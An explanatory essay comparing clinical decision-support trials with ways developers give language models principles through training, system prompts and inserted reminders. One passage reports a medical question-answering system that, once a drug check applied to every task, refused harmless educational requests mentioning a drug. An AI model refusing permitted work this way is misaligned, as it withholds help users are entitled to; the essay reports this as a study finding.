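# What clinical decision support research suggests about giving language models principles at inference time

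## What are guideline prompts in medicine, and how do they resemble principles given to a model?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific recommendations or warnings while they care for the patient. Hospitals have used it for about fifty years, largely to help clinicians follow clinical guidelines more closely, which are recommendations that expert panels base on medical evidence. Researchers have tested it in well over a hundred controlled trials, most of which measured whether it changed what clinicians did.

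Developers of large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, face a related problem. They have principles, which are natural-language statements of how a model should behave, ranging from broad values such as honesty to specific rules such as a ban on quoting song lyrics. They want the model to act on the right principle at the right moment. Developers do some of this work in training by changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. They now do much of it at inference time, when the trained model is answering. They can write principles into the prompt (the text a model receives before it answers), look up the ones that apply, or insert a reminder partway through a conversation. The clinical trials are a large body of evidence on what happens when trained professionals receive written guidance during a task, and they may hold lessons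 for people who give guidance to models.

One case from medicine and one from language models show the resemblance. In the medical case, a doctor is treating a urinary infection in a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. She selects trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. The ordering software compares the new order with the patient's medication list, finds the pair in its table of interactions and displays a warning before the order goes through. Researchers think this antibiotic slows an enzyme that helps break down warfarin and disturbs the gut bacteria that make vitamin K, which the blood needs to clot. *Warfarin and Antibiotics* reviews one study that linked the antibiotic to 2.7 times the odds of hospital admission for bleeding in long-term warfarin users aged 65 or older, and another that estimated about five times the rate of such admissions. The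 doctor can choose another antibiotic, keep this one and order extra blood tests, or dismiss the warning.

For models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline that uses Claude, Anthropic's model, to answer its customers. The airline's instructions include the line "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to." Suppose a customer asks whether the storm over the airport is clearing. Claude receives the rule along with the question, but no reason for the rule. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat the rule as a new employee would, by guessing that the airline does not want to seem to give authoritative advice about delays and telling the customer that this is something staff can't discuss.

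In both cases, someone who is not present wrote the guidance in advance, and the recipient gets it during the work. But the drug warning appears after the doctor has made a choice, whereas the airline's rule is in place before the model starts to respond. The warning also contains a fact about risk to a patient, which the doctor can check against what she knows, while the airline's rule contains only its author's wishes.

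### The forms of clinical decision support

Most of the trials concern messages on a screen. An alert warns about an action that the clinician is taking, such as prescribing two drugs that interact. A reminder prompts the clinician to do something not yet done, such as giving a vaccination that is due. "Guideline prompt" will cover both here: any on-screen message that tells a clinician what a guideline recommends for this patient. (A guideline prompt is something a doctor sees, while a model's prompt is text that the model processes.)

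Decision support also takes less intrusive forms, such as order sets and reference links. An order set is a prepared list of orders for one condition, so a doctor admitting a patient with pneumonia can tick the recommended tests and drugs on a single page. A reference link appears beside an order, and the doctor can click it to read more. In *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions*, Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues distinguish advice that arrives automatically from advice that the clinician has to request. Their definition includes advice on paper, which 20 of the 66 trials they reviewed used.

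Alerts differ in how hard they are to get past. Some appear at the edge of the screen and don't interrupt the clinician. A soft stop, which *SimClinician* (2025) describes as a small added friction, requires an extra click or a brief justification for going ahead. A hard stop blocks the order. Overriding an alert means dismissing it and proceeding, which is appropriate when the alert did not fit the patient.

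Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, use a narrower definition than Van de Velde's group. They pooled 122 trials and included only on-screen tools meant to improve physicians' adherence to a recommended process of care, which is what the clinician does (prescribes, tests, vaccinates) rather than what then happens to the patient. They chose process of care as their main measure because the software is immediately meant to change the clinician's behaviour. Whether the patient benefits also depends on how strongly the recommended act affects health.

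The same distinction applies to models, where it is easy to overlook. An experiment that scores whether a reply complied with a written rule measures something like process of care, not whether the user was better off.

### From a guideline to an action

Guidelines are written in prose, so before software can use one, somebody has to turn it into a condition that a computer can test against a patient's record. For example, "Avoid this antibiotic in patients on warfarin" becomes a list of product codes for each drug, a rule about how recent a warfarin prescription must be to count as current, and a triggering event, in this case the doctor entering an order. When the event occurs and the condition holds, the software displays a message, which the clinician may or may not read before acting.

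Each step can go wrong. If another clinic prescribed the warfarin and the hospital's record lacks it, the condition is false and no message appears. If the code list is too broad, the message appears for patients it does not concern. *Validity of a clinical decision rule based alert system* (2013), which describes a system that helps hospital pharmacists adjust doses for patients with failing kidneys, reports that some of the original recommendations were too vague to encode cleanly. *Retrieval-Augmented Framework for LLM-Based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes older systems as manually encoded knowledge of this sort, effective in narrow settings but prone to false alarms and poor with complex or ambiguous cases.

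A language model removes one of these steps. It can take the guideline as prose, so nobody has to write the code lists. But the model must still decide whether each rule's condition holds, and with a long list of rules in its prompt, it must do so on every reply. If the developer sends only selected rules, a search program or a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) does part of this work beforehand. Like the hospital's software, that program can send nothing when a rule applies or send a message when it does not.

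### Three routes by which a model gets its principles

The deepest way to give a model principles is through training. A developer writes a set of principles for the model, called a constitution or model specification, and uses it to shape the weights. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude helps produce the training material by writing conversations to which the constitution is relevant, writing replies in line with its values, and ranking alternative replies. Anthropic can then train later models on the results. The model doesn't then need the text in its prompt when it answers. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long statement of values that was not in its prompt, and how Anthropic confirmed that the statement came from training. The official version has more than 35,000 tokens (a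 token is a word or part of one), over ten times the length of the standing instructions that Anthropic published for the same model.

Those standing instructions are the system prompt, which the developer or deployer places before a conversation. Anthropic's *System Prompts* collects the prompts for its consumer apps, where they supply the current date and encourage particular behaviour. Developers can change a system prompt faster than they could count on retraining a model. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the prompts of two successive models and found a long new section against reproducing lyrics, which had appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic.

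A developer can also choose guidance to fit the current input or situation. Retrieval means selecting a few passages or rules from a larger store and adding them to the prompt for one input. For a model, a reminder is a short instruction inserted during a conversation or task. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's collection lists six reminders and warnings that the company may send when a classifier flags the user's message or some other condition is met. One helps the model keep to its instructions in long conversations. Under the prompt, Claude should act on that reminder if it is relevant and otherwise continue as normal.

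Since May 2026 outside developers have been able to do something similar. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes how to append an instruction at the point where it becomes relevant. The instruction takes precedence over both the user's wishes and earlier system instructions if they conflict with it. A developer can make it last for a single turn, so that repeated reminders do not "pile up". Much of the stated motive is cost, because changing the opening system prompt forces the provider to process the whole conversation again, while adding a line at the end does not. So the existence of these tools is not by itself evidence that late instructions work better than early ones.

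At inference time, the airline could keep its weather rule in the system prompt, where it would accompany every question, even those about baggage and refunds. Or it could insert the rule only when a customer mentions the weather, which would resemble a drug alert.

| How the model gets the principle | Clinical counterpart | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a constitution | Medical education | A developer can replace every copy of a model at once; a profession retrains slowly |
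| Standing system prompt | A guideline on the shelf | The model processes the whole prompt for every reply; a doctor may never open the book |
| Rule or reminder selected for the moment | A guideline prompt at the point of care | The rule usually arrives before the model has drafted anything; a drug alert follows the doctor's choice |

The pairing in the middle row is the weakest. A guideline on a shelf fails mainly because nobody consults it, whereas a model always receives its system prompt. The prompt can still have too little influence on the reply, and experiments are needed to test whether it does.

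### What the comparison assumes

For the clinical evidence to carry over, three things have to be roughly true of models as well as of doctors.

One assumption is that the recipient can already do what the guidance recommends. A vaccination reminder works on a doctor who knows how to vaccinate but has forgotten or not got round to it. In the control groups that Kwan and colleagues examined, a median of 39.4% of patients received the recommended care without any prompt. This is consistent with clinicians being able to give such care but often not doing so. The evidence for models is more mixed. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) analysed 178 failures by a language model that reviewed British patients' medicines. Only 14% were errors of fact, a category that included misapplied guidelines. The other 86% were failures to reason about the situation,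 including 49 cases in which the model did not adjust a protocol to the individual patient. Missing knowledge was seldom the problem, which supports the assumption. But a reminder that restated the protocol would not have helped in those 49 cases, and might have made things worse.

The comparison also assumes that attention to guidance is limited, so each added message uses some of it up. In medicine, this idea underlies alert fatigue, a declining response to alerts that people attribute to the alerts' number, repetition or irrelevance. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible mechanisms. Clinicians may be overloaded by their work and by the effort of telling informative alerts from uninformative ones, or they may grow desensitised to an alert they have seen many times. A very long prompt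 could plausibly overload a model in a similar way. A model whose weights stay fixed and which starts each conversation afresh would not become desensitised over months, although repeated copies of a reminder could have some such effect within one conversation.

Too much guidance also seems to harm models, though not in the way it harms doctors. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports that the company shortened its coding tool's instructions because newer models did better with fewer. An Anthropic engineer explained that examples tended to constrain them. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system that answers medical questions in several steps, including a mandatory check of drugs against the patient's condition, intended for writing tasks. When the developers extended the check to every type of task, the score fell by 13.8 percentage points on a sample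 of 50, because the model began to refuse educational requests that merely mentioned a drug. Doctors who see too many irrelevant warnings tend to ignore them, whereas this model gave an irrelevant check too much weight. The sample is small, but if the pattern is common, the clinical advice to send fewer, more relevant messages could also apply to models, for a different reason.

Finally, the comparison assumes that the recipient sometimes has good reason to depart from the guidance. Clinicians override most drug warnings, and some of those overrides are sound. *Quality of anticoagulation and use of warfarin-interacting medications in long-term care* accepts that some patients on warfarin need an interacting drug, and recommends prompt blood tests after it is prescribed. Developers make similar allowances. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to strict rules because rules fail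 to anticipate every situation, and they compare Claude to an experienced professional who would not be given a rigid checklist. OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), contains defaults that context alone can set aside. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the default against swearing.

Models have less freedom than doctors to depart from their guidance, however. A doctor who thinks an alert is wrong for her patient has a professional duty to say so and act accordingly. Both companies keep a small set of rules that no user or deployer can lift. Claude should also generally obey a business's restrictive instruction under Anthropic's document if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for it, even an unstated one, so a model that thinks the weather rule is unhelpful is mostly supposed to follow it.

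Comparing guideline prompts with principles given to a model requires an inference from clinicians to models, and little work tests it directly. Helwig (2026), in *Memory as Infrastructure*, comes close to drawing the link. He spent eight months developing a large research program with an AI coding agent (a model that carries out programming tasks on its own) and built a system that retrieves notes on past decisions and inserts them into the agent's prompt. He cites clinical studies of alert fatigue to justify limiting the alarms that reach the human operator, and extends the idea to the agent by argument. He writes that the agent "plausibly" learns to skim irrelevant insertions, and later that both human and agent lose trust in a channel with each irrelevant message and regain it only through relevant ones. He did not measure whether the agent lost trust in this way, though he cites other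 studies in which irrelevant context made models' output worse.

Helwig's records describe three consecutive sessions early in the project in which the agent proposed building a component that already existed, although the relevant design documents were in its prompt each time. He later added filters so that a note appears only when the request concerns building, investigating or deciding something and shares rare words with the note. Over ten days the system inserted notes for three of 68 prompts, and he judged all three relevant. This shows that the filters were selective, but not that the agent behaved better, since the project had no comparison period without the system. Helwig has published a plan to switch off the insertions for fourteen days and count how often the agent sets out to rebuild something that already exists.

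## How much do guideline prompts change what clinicians do?

Helwig's planned test, which compares the same agent with and without inserted notes, resembles an early and influential trial of computer reminders in medicine. McDonald (1976), in *Protocol-based computer reminders*, gave doctors at an outpatient clinic suggestions generated by a computer from 390 rules. When a patient's record met a rule's condition, the computer printed a suggestion for the doctor to see at the visit, such as checking a symptom, ordering a test or changing a treatment. For instance, if the patient was taking a diuretic, which can lower potassium in the blood, the suggestion was to measure the patient's potassium.

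Tang's *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man* describes the trial's crossover design. One group of residents (doctors in specialist training) received the suggestions for about two months while another group worked without them, and then the groups swapped. Each doctor worked under both conditions, so a difference in skill between the groups cannot explain the result. McDonald checked the paper forms from each visit to see whether the doctor had done what the rules recommended. Doctors acted about twice as often when they had the suggestions. This was true of all three kinds of suggestion and at every level of training.

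The swap also gives rough evidence that at least part of the effect ended when the reminders did. In the second period, the doctors without reminders had just spent two months with them. If they had fully kept up their improved habits, they would have raised the average for unprompted care towards the average for prompted care. The twofold gap would then have been possible only if the other group had acted on almost nothing before it saw any reminders, which seems unlikely.

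Some reminders, however, have effects that last after they stop. *The effectiveness of computer reminders for improving quality assessment for point-of-care testing*, a trial in general practices, reports a "strong legacy effect" after reminders to carry out quality checks on tests done in the practice. This may be because such checks are a routine that a practice can schedule, whereas McDonald's reminders concerned a particular patient on a particular day. A language model whose weights stay fixed should show no legacy effect from one conversation to the next, so a developer who relies on a reminder has to keep sending it.

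### Forgetting and not knowing

McDonald concluded that the doctors had overlooked things they meant to do mainly because people have limited memory and attention, rather than because of ignorance. He also complained that primary care doctors' time was already "saturated". The similar results across levels of training fit his view, because reminders that worked by supplying missing knowledge should have helped the least experienced doctors most.

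McDonald, Wilson and McCabe (1980), in *Physician response to computer reminders*, added citations of the medical literature to the reminders and kept reprints of the cited articles close at hand. The reminders again increased the doctors' response, but the citations had no significant effect on it and did not prompt the doctors to read any of the articles. Perhaps the doctors already agreed with the recommendations. They may also have been too busy to read, so this experiment does not cleanly separate overload from ignorance.

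*Reminders to Physicians from an Introspective Computer Medical Record* (McDonald, Hui and colleagues, 1984) provides better evidence. It reports a two-year trial of computer reminders, based on 1,490 rules, in a general medicine clinic. *Effectiveness of educational interventions for healthcare workers on vaccination dialogue* summarises the trial's results for vaccines. Doctors in both groups reported strong intentions to vaccinate. Those who received reminders acted on 46% of the indications for influenza vaccine and 51% of those for pneumococcal vaccine, compared with 20% and 14% for those who didn't. Doctors' intentions predicted what they did only in the group with reminders. Because the researchers measured intentions separately from actions, this is fairly direct support for the idea that reminders help people do what they already want to do.

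Still, about half of the vaccinations that were due did not happen even with a reminder, so forgetting was not the only obstacle. The doctors also endorsed these guidelines, which Tang thinks is probably why they accepted the computer so easily. A reminder to do something the doctor doubts might work less well.

### The average effect

Later trials found much smaller gains than McDonald's. Shojania, Jennings and colleagues (2009), in *On screen point of care computer reminders to improve care and health*, reviewed 28 studies for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. They included only reminders shown on screen in a computer system clinicians routinely used, which excluded paper reminders like McDonald's. The median improvement in recommended care was 4.2 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.8 to 18.8 points. When the reviewers took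 only the best result from each study, the median rose to 5.6 points.

Several of the same researchers later repeated the review with far more data, so the two reviews are not independent. Kwan and colleagues searched for trials up to August 2019 and pooled 122 of them, with 1,203,053 patients and 10,790 clinicians. Decision support increased the share of patients who received the recommended care by an average of 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). The gain was 4.4 points for prescribing, 5.9 for vaccination, 6.8 for ordering tests and 7.1 for documentation.

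Most of these trials assigned whole practices or individual doctors, rather than individual patients, to receive the prompts. This makes sense because a doctor who sees a prompt for one patient may remember it for the next. But patients of the same doctor tend to receive similar care, so a hundred patients of one doctor provide less information than a hundred patients of different doctors. Some of the original analyses didn't account for this, so their results looked more precise than they were. Kwan and colleagues used the number of patients in each trial to widen the margins of error accordingly.

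In the control groups, a median of 39.4% of patients received the care that the guideline recommends. A gain of 5.8 points from prompts raises that to about 45%, so more than half of patients still do not get that care. Of the roughly 61 patients in every hundred who would have gone without it, about six, or one in ten, get it because of prompts. Even if each trial contributes only its largest improvement, the average gain is 8.5 points and more than half of patients still go without.

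This result is expressed as an absolute difference, which is one percentage minus another. Many reviews instead report an odds ratio. The odds of receiving care are the share of patients who receive it divided by the share who don't, and the odds ratio is the odds with prompts divided by the odds without. In this example, 39.4% of the control group receives care, so the odds are 39.4 / 60.6, or 0.65. With prompts, 45.2% receive it, so the odds are 45.2 / 54.8, or 0.82, and the odds ratio is about 1.27.

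Kwan and colleagues also pooled the trials' odds ratios and got 1.43, which implies a larger effect. If 39.4% of patients received the care without prompts, an odds ratio of 1.43 would raise that to about 48%, a gain of nearly nine points rather than six. The two summaries can differ because the trials started from very different levels of care. The same odds ratio means a gain of only about four points when 10% of patients receive the care without prompts, and about three points when 90% do. Estimating how many patients a prompt affects therefore requires the starting level as well as the odds ratio.

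An odds ratio is also easy to misread as a relative change in likelihood. Tsang, Planner and colleagues (2026), in *Digital patient safety interventions in primary care*, reviewed 74 randomised trials and found an odds ratio of 1.46 for measures of medication safety, such as avoiding inappropriate prescriptions and medication errors. They describe this as "a 46% greater likelihood" of improvement. But if 39.4% of patients received safe care to begin with, an odds ratio of 1.46 would raise the share to about 49%, a relative increase of only about a quarter.

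The review by Tsang's group is the largest recent check on the earlier estimate, and it broadly confirms it. For decision support alone, the odds ratio for medication safety was 1.21. From a starting level of 39.4%, that would be a gain of four to five percentage points, close to the 4.4 points that Kwan and colleagues found for prescribing. Many of the review's trials combined decision support with other measures, such as audit and feedback, in which clinicians receive a report on their own past performance. Decision support with audit and feedback had a higher odds ratio, 1.75, but different trials tested the different combinations, so something other than the feedback could explain the difference.

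Even these figures may be somewhat too high. Tsang and colleagues found signs that small trials reported larger effects, a pattern that can arise when small trials with disappointing results go unpublished. When they kept only the trials at low risk of bias, the overall odds ratio for medication safety fell from 1.46 to 1.27.

Studies with weaker designs also report benefits more often. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies of alerts and similar prompts at the moment of prescribing. Of the 56 studies that compared prescribing before and after an alert was introduced, or tracked prescribing over time, 50 reported a benefit, compared with eight of the 13 randomised trials. Prescribing can change for many reasons during a study, and most of the non-randomised studies did not even account for the time of year. Similarly, if a model behaves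 better in the month after a developer adds a principle to its system prompt, the principle may not be the cause, because the users or their questions may also have changed.

### How much the effect varies

An average of 5.8 points conceals very different results. In the top quarter of the trials that Kwan and colleagues pooled, the gains ranged from 10 to 62 points. Some spread would occur by chance even if every prompt worked equally well, because each trial observes a limited number of patients. The statistic I² estimates how much of the spread is more than chance:

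I² = variance from real differences between trials / (variance from real differences + variance from chance)

Kwan and colleagues obtained an I² of 76%, so real differences accounted for about three times as much of the variance as chance did. I² does not measure the size of those differences in percentage points, so the range matters too. The confidence interval of 4.0 to 7.6 describes uncertainty about the average effect, and the effect of a hospital's next prompt could easily fall outside it.

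Statisticians often advise against averaging results this varied. Kwan and colleagues averaged them anyway, partly to show how little we can learn from the trials about when a prompt will work. The features and settings they examined left most of the variation unexplained, and they conclude that getting a worthwhile improvement is still "largely a case of trial and error".

Results since then have been just as uneven, even among prompts with similar aims. *Learnings from Implementation Strategies to Improve Lipid Management* describes three American trials of prompts about cholesterol treatment. In one, with 4,131 patients at 28 primary care practices, prompts to clinicians led more patients to start a statin. Another, with 82 cardiologists, found no change in statin prescribing after six months. In the third, with 96 clinicians, those who saw alerts stepped up treatment for slightly more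 patients, but the difference was not statistically significant. A single tool's effect can also vary by condition. *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease* describes one that improved treatment for heart failure but not for high cholesterol or atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises stroke risk.

Atrial fibrillation seems to be a hard case more generally. *Clinical decision support systems to optimize adherence to anticoagulant guidelines* pooled nine randomised trials with 25,573 patients and found no significant increase in the number who received anticoagulants, the drugs that prevent clots. Results were better around surgery, where *Outcomes of clinical decision support systems in real-world perioperative care* found an odds ratio of 3.24 for following guidelines, which would raise adherence from a starting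 level of 39.4% to about 68%. But this estimate pools only seven studies, and their results differed by far more than chance would explain (I² of 99%), so the average is a poor guide to how any one system will perform, even within surgery.

Kwan and colleagues suspect that many hospitals choose prompts because they are easy to install, without asking why clinicians act as they do. Their example is a pop-up that lists the approved uses of a broad-spectrum antibiotic, a drug that kills many kinds of bacteria. Doctors are supposed to use these drugs sparingly so that bacteria do not become resistant. But a doctor with a very sick patient is mainly worried that the patient will get worse, so Kwan and colleagues expect many doctors to ignore the message.

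A large trial has since shown that a prompt can work if it addresses that worry. Gohil, Septimus and Kleinman (2024), in *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia*, randomised 59 hospitals, which treated 44,780 adults during the intervention period. The prompt gave doctors an estimate of each patient's risk of infection with resistant bacteria and recommended a standard antibiotic if the risk was low. Use of the broader drugs fell by 28.4%. *In INSPIRE Trials, Automated Prompts Reduced Unnecessary Prescribing of Extended-Spectrum Antibiotics* (Rethinking Clinical Trials, 2025) describes a companion trial of 60,725 patients with skin infections, in which use of the broader drugs fell by 28%.

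These results are impressive, but they do not overturn the earlier average. A fall of 28% is a relative change, so it is not comparable with a gain of 5.8 percentage points. Gohil and colleagues make clear that the hospitals in the pneumonia trial gave doctors education and feedback along with the prompts. The trial compared this whole package with routine practice, so it doesn't show how much effect the prompts had on their own.

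Across four such trials, between 65% and 84% of the reduction persisted after the first days in hospital and through the rest of the stay, according to CIDRAP's *Benefits from computerized antibiotic stewardship prompt continue through hospital stay, study finds*. This doesn't necessarily show that the doctors learned from the prompts. Most courses of the broader drugs began in those first days, so a prompt that prevented a patient from starting one could also remove the need for a doctor to stop it later.

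### From better care to better health

The effect on patients' health is much smaller than the effect on care. Thirty of the trials that Kwan and colleagues reviewed reported a yes-or-no clinical endpoint, such as whether patients reached a target blood pressure or had to return to hospital. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from a worsening of 0.7 points to an improvement of 1.9. The median change in blood pressure was a fall of 1 mm Hg in the lower reading and a rise of 1 mm Hg in the upper one.

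Simple arithmetic explains much of the gap between changes in care and changes in patients' health. Suppose prompts lead doctors to prescribe a blood pressure drug to 5.8 more patients in every hundred. If the drug brings one in five of those patients to their target blood pressure, the share of patients at target rises by about 1.2 percentage points. If it works for only one in twenty, the share rises by about 0.3 points. Some patients will not take the drug, and others would have reached the target without it. Many other recommended actions, such as filling in part of the record, affect health even less directly.

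The effect of safety warnings shrinks even more between prescribing and patient outcomes, because most errors do no harm. Tsang and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of medication errors lead to an injury. At that rate, a warning system would have to prevent about a hundred errors to prevent one injury. A trial large enough to detect a change in prescribing can easily be too small to detect a change in injuries, so finding no significant effect on patients is weak evidence that the warnings don't help them.

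This problem affects the evidence on drug interaction alerts like the warfarin warning. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight suitable studies, with a total of 43,413 patients. The alerts changed prescribing modestly but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted. Deaths were slightly more common with the alerts (0.14% against 0.07%), but so rare that the difference could easily be chance.

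| Review | Change in what clinicians did | Change in what happened to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Shojania and colleagues | Median gain of 4.2 points | Median gain of 2.5 points, in eight comparisons |
| Kwan and colleagues | Average gain of 5.8 points | Median gain of 0.3 points, in 30 trials |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Odds ratio of 2.08 for prescribing (95% CI 1.01 to 4.27) | Odds ratio of 0.86 for harmful interactions (0.56 to 1.34; below 1 is better) |
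| Tsang and colleagues | Odds ratio of 1.46 for medication safety and 1.77 for other safety measures | Odds ratio of 1.17 for avoiding adverse events (1.06 to 1.30; above 1 is better) |

The last row shows the most encouraging result for patients. If 5% of patients would otherwise have an adverse event, such as an emergency admission, an odds ratio of 1.17 would reduce that to about 4.3%. But this result comes from only 12 trials, and eight of them tested combinations of measures rather than prompts alone.

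Some apparent benefits to patients are implausibly large. The review of anticoagulant prompts found that decision support was associated with an 82% lower risk of heart attack and an 89% lower risk of stroke and similar events, although the prompts had not significantly changed how many patients received the drugs. Without a clear change in treatment, such large reductions more likely reflect a small number of events or differences between the trials.

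A prompt can also change the doctor's action as intended and still leave a patient worse off. The review of 69 prescribing studies includes a randomised trial of an alert that made it very hard to order warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The alert reduced these orders, but some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late and others had their warfarin stopped by mistake. The researchers ended the trial early.

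Small gains can still be worthwhile, and Kwan and colleagues give vaccination and cancer screening as examples, because good evidence links them to better health and very many people are eligible. Among a million people due for a vaccine, a gain of 5.9 percentage points would mean 59,000 more vaccinations, and each further prompt costs little once the software is in place. Where the link to health is weak, they doubt that a few extra points justify adding to the messages clinicians already get.

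None of these trials involved a language model, so we can't use them to predict how far a principle in a prompt will change a model's behaviour. MDIA, the medical system whose mandatory drug check led it to refuse harmless requests, may show a similar gap between following guidance and achieving its purpose, but the test was small. To learn whether the airline's weather rule helps, a developer would have to run the assistant with and without the rule and count how many passengers missed a flight after relying on a chatbot's guess about a delay.

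## Which features make a guideline prompt work?

Hospitals would need less of the trial and error that Kwan and colleagues describe if researchers could tell which features separate the prompts that work from those that don't. Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas made an early attempt to identify these features in *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (2005). They reviewed 70 studies with about 6,000 clinicians and 130,000 patients, and found that decision support significantly improved practice in 68% of the trials. They then tested which of 15 features that experts had repeatedly recommended tended to appear in the successful systems.

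### What successful prompts had in common

Four features independently predicted success, and automatic delivery was the strongest predictor. The warfarin warning appears without the doctor asking for it, unlike an interaction checker that she has to open. Support succeeded 75% of the time when it was automatic and never when clinicians had to seek it out.

Systems also did better if they recommended an action instead of only assessing the patient. In an example from Kawamoto and colleagues, the assessment is that a patient is at high risk of coronary artery disease, and the recommendation is that the patient start a beta blocker. Another predictor of success was giving the advice at the time and place of the decision, such as in a message that appears while the doctor is writing the order rather than in a letter a week later. The last predictor was using a computer to generate the advice.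 A clerk who goes through paper charts to find patients due for a test will miss some of them, and a program that checks every record is more consistent. Of the 32 systems with all four features, 30 improved practice. Kawamoto's group concluded that good decision support minimises the effort needed to get advice and act on it.

Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013), in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, repeated the analysis with 162 randomised trials, 58% of which showed an improvement in care or in patients' health. In this larger set, neither automatic delivery nor delivery at the time of care predicted success. Systems built into the software that doctors use for records and orders were more likely to succeed in the 2005 review but much less likely to in the 2013 one. Roshanov's group suggests that a prompt may have less effect when it appears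 alongside many others.

Both reviews favor requiring clinicians to give a reason for departing from the advice, and both found some support for showing the advice to patients. Kwan and colleagues, who measured the gain in recommended care rather than the chance of success, also found larger effects when a prompt required a reason.

| Feature of the prompt | Kawamoto and colleagues: difference in success rate | Roshanov and colleagues: odds ratio for success | Kwan and colleagues: percentage points added to the gain in care |
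|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives without the clinician asking | 75 points | No significant association | 2.4 (−3.5 to 8.2) |
| Recommends an action | 35 points | Not among the six main factors | 0 (−4.4 to 4.5) |
| Arrives at the time and place of the decision | 48 points | No significant association | All trials had this feature |
| Appears inside record or ordering software | 37 points | 0.37 (0.17 to 0.80) | All trials had this feature |
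| Requires a reason for departing | 41 points | 11.23 (1.98 to 63.72) | 4.8 (0.1 to 9.6) |

The odds ratio of 11.23 has a very wide confidence interval. If the starting success rate is 58%, an odds ratio of 11.23 would raise it to about 94%, while an odds ratio of 1.98, the lower end of the interval, would raise it to about 73%.

Part of the conflict probably comes from overfitting, which happens when a statistical model has so many variables that it fits coincidences in the data. Kawamoto's group tested 15 features on 71 comparisons, only 23 of which were failures. With so few failures, some feature is likely to be missing from most of them by chance. Roshanov and colleagues use a rule of thumb of at least ten failures for each feature, and calculate that testing 15 features would have taken 460 studies. They limited their own main analysis to six features. Lobach accepts the criticism in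 *The road to effective clinical decision support* (2013), although he had worked on the 2005 review. He notes that the review had acknowledged the risk, and writes that knowledge of the field "may have taken a step backwards".

A feature can also stop predicting success because nearly every system has it. Of the trials that Kwan's group analysed, 90 showed clinicians the advice in full and only 13 made them click to see it. That is too few to estimate the effect of automatic delivery precisely enough to confirm or refute the 2005 result.

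### Why the features explain so little

Kwan and colleagues tested 18 features of prompts. Besides requiring a reason, the most promising was letting the clinician carry out the recommended action from the prompt, for example ordering the vaccine with one click. This added 4.4 percentage points (0.9 to 7.9) to the gain in recommended care. Designing the prompt with alert fatigue in mind added 1.7 points, but the interval (−3.5 to 6.8) is too wide to show whether it helped. Consulting users during development and putting supporting information on the screen made no detectable difference.

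These figures are associations. Each trial compared a prompt with usual care, mostly by random assignment, so it can show whether that prompt worked, but nobody randomly assigned the features. A hospital that requires doctors to justify their decisions has probably chosen a problem it takes seriously, and it may also have more staff to maintain the system. Roshanov's group found that trials run by a system's own developers had 4.35 times the odds of success, although who runs a trial is not a feature of the prompt. Developers may know better how to fit their system into a clinic, or they may be less willing to publish disappointing results.

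Testing many features at once also makes false positives more likely. If none of the 18 features had any effect and the tests were independent, the probability that at least one would reach the usual 5% threshold for significance is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. The result for requiring a reason only just reached that threshold.

Kwan and colleagues then put the most promising variables into a single model and removed the weakest step by step. No feature of the prompts remained, and the two significant predictors left were that the patients were children and that few patients had received the recommended care to begin with. A designer can control these only by choosing where to use a prompt. Even with both in the model, the variation between trials was essentially unchanged.

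A rough calculation shows how a feature can raise the average and still explain little of the variation. If the trials carried similar weight, the confidence interval around the average gain implies that their results had a standard deviation of about ten points, or a variance of about 100. A feature that adds *d* points and appears in a share *p* of trials accounts for this much of the variance:

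variance explained = *p*(1 − *p*)*d*²

Twenty of the 122 trials required a reason, a share (*p*) of 0.16. With *d* at 4.8, the result is about 3. The corresponding figure for letting clinicians act from within the prompt is about 5. Even if both associations were causal, they would leave roughly nine-tenths of the variation unexplained.

Sarkar and Samal, in an editorial on Kwan's review, suggest that much of the difference comes from factors other than the prompt. A reminder does not give a doctor more time for preventive care or bring patients to their appointments. They recommend combining prompts with training and other measures. This is plausible, but Kwan's data give it little support. Trials that added education had slightly smaller gains than those that didn't, and trials that added other measures had slightly larger ones, but chance could explain both differences.

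Direct comparisons of two versions of a prompt avoid most of these problems. Kawamoto and colleagues found a few such experiments among their trials. These supported asking for a reason, giving clinicians periodic feedback and sharing recommendations with patients. Stronger wording, more specific recommendations and citations of research made little difference. The result for citations matches McDonald's experience that nobody read the reprints.

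In one randomised trial of reminders about cancer screening, requiring doctors to respond increased the screening they ordered. Doctors answered 21% of the time that the reminder did not apply because the patient's electronic record was incomplete, and 10% of the time that the patient had refused. A required response can therefore put pressure on the doctor and also help the people who maintain the rules find where those rules are wrong.

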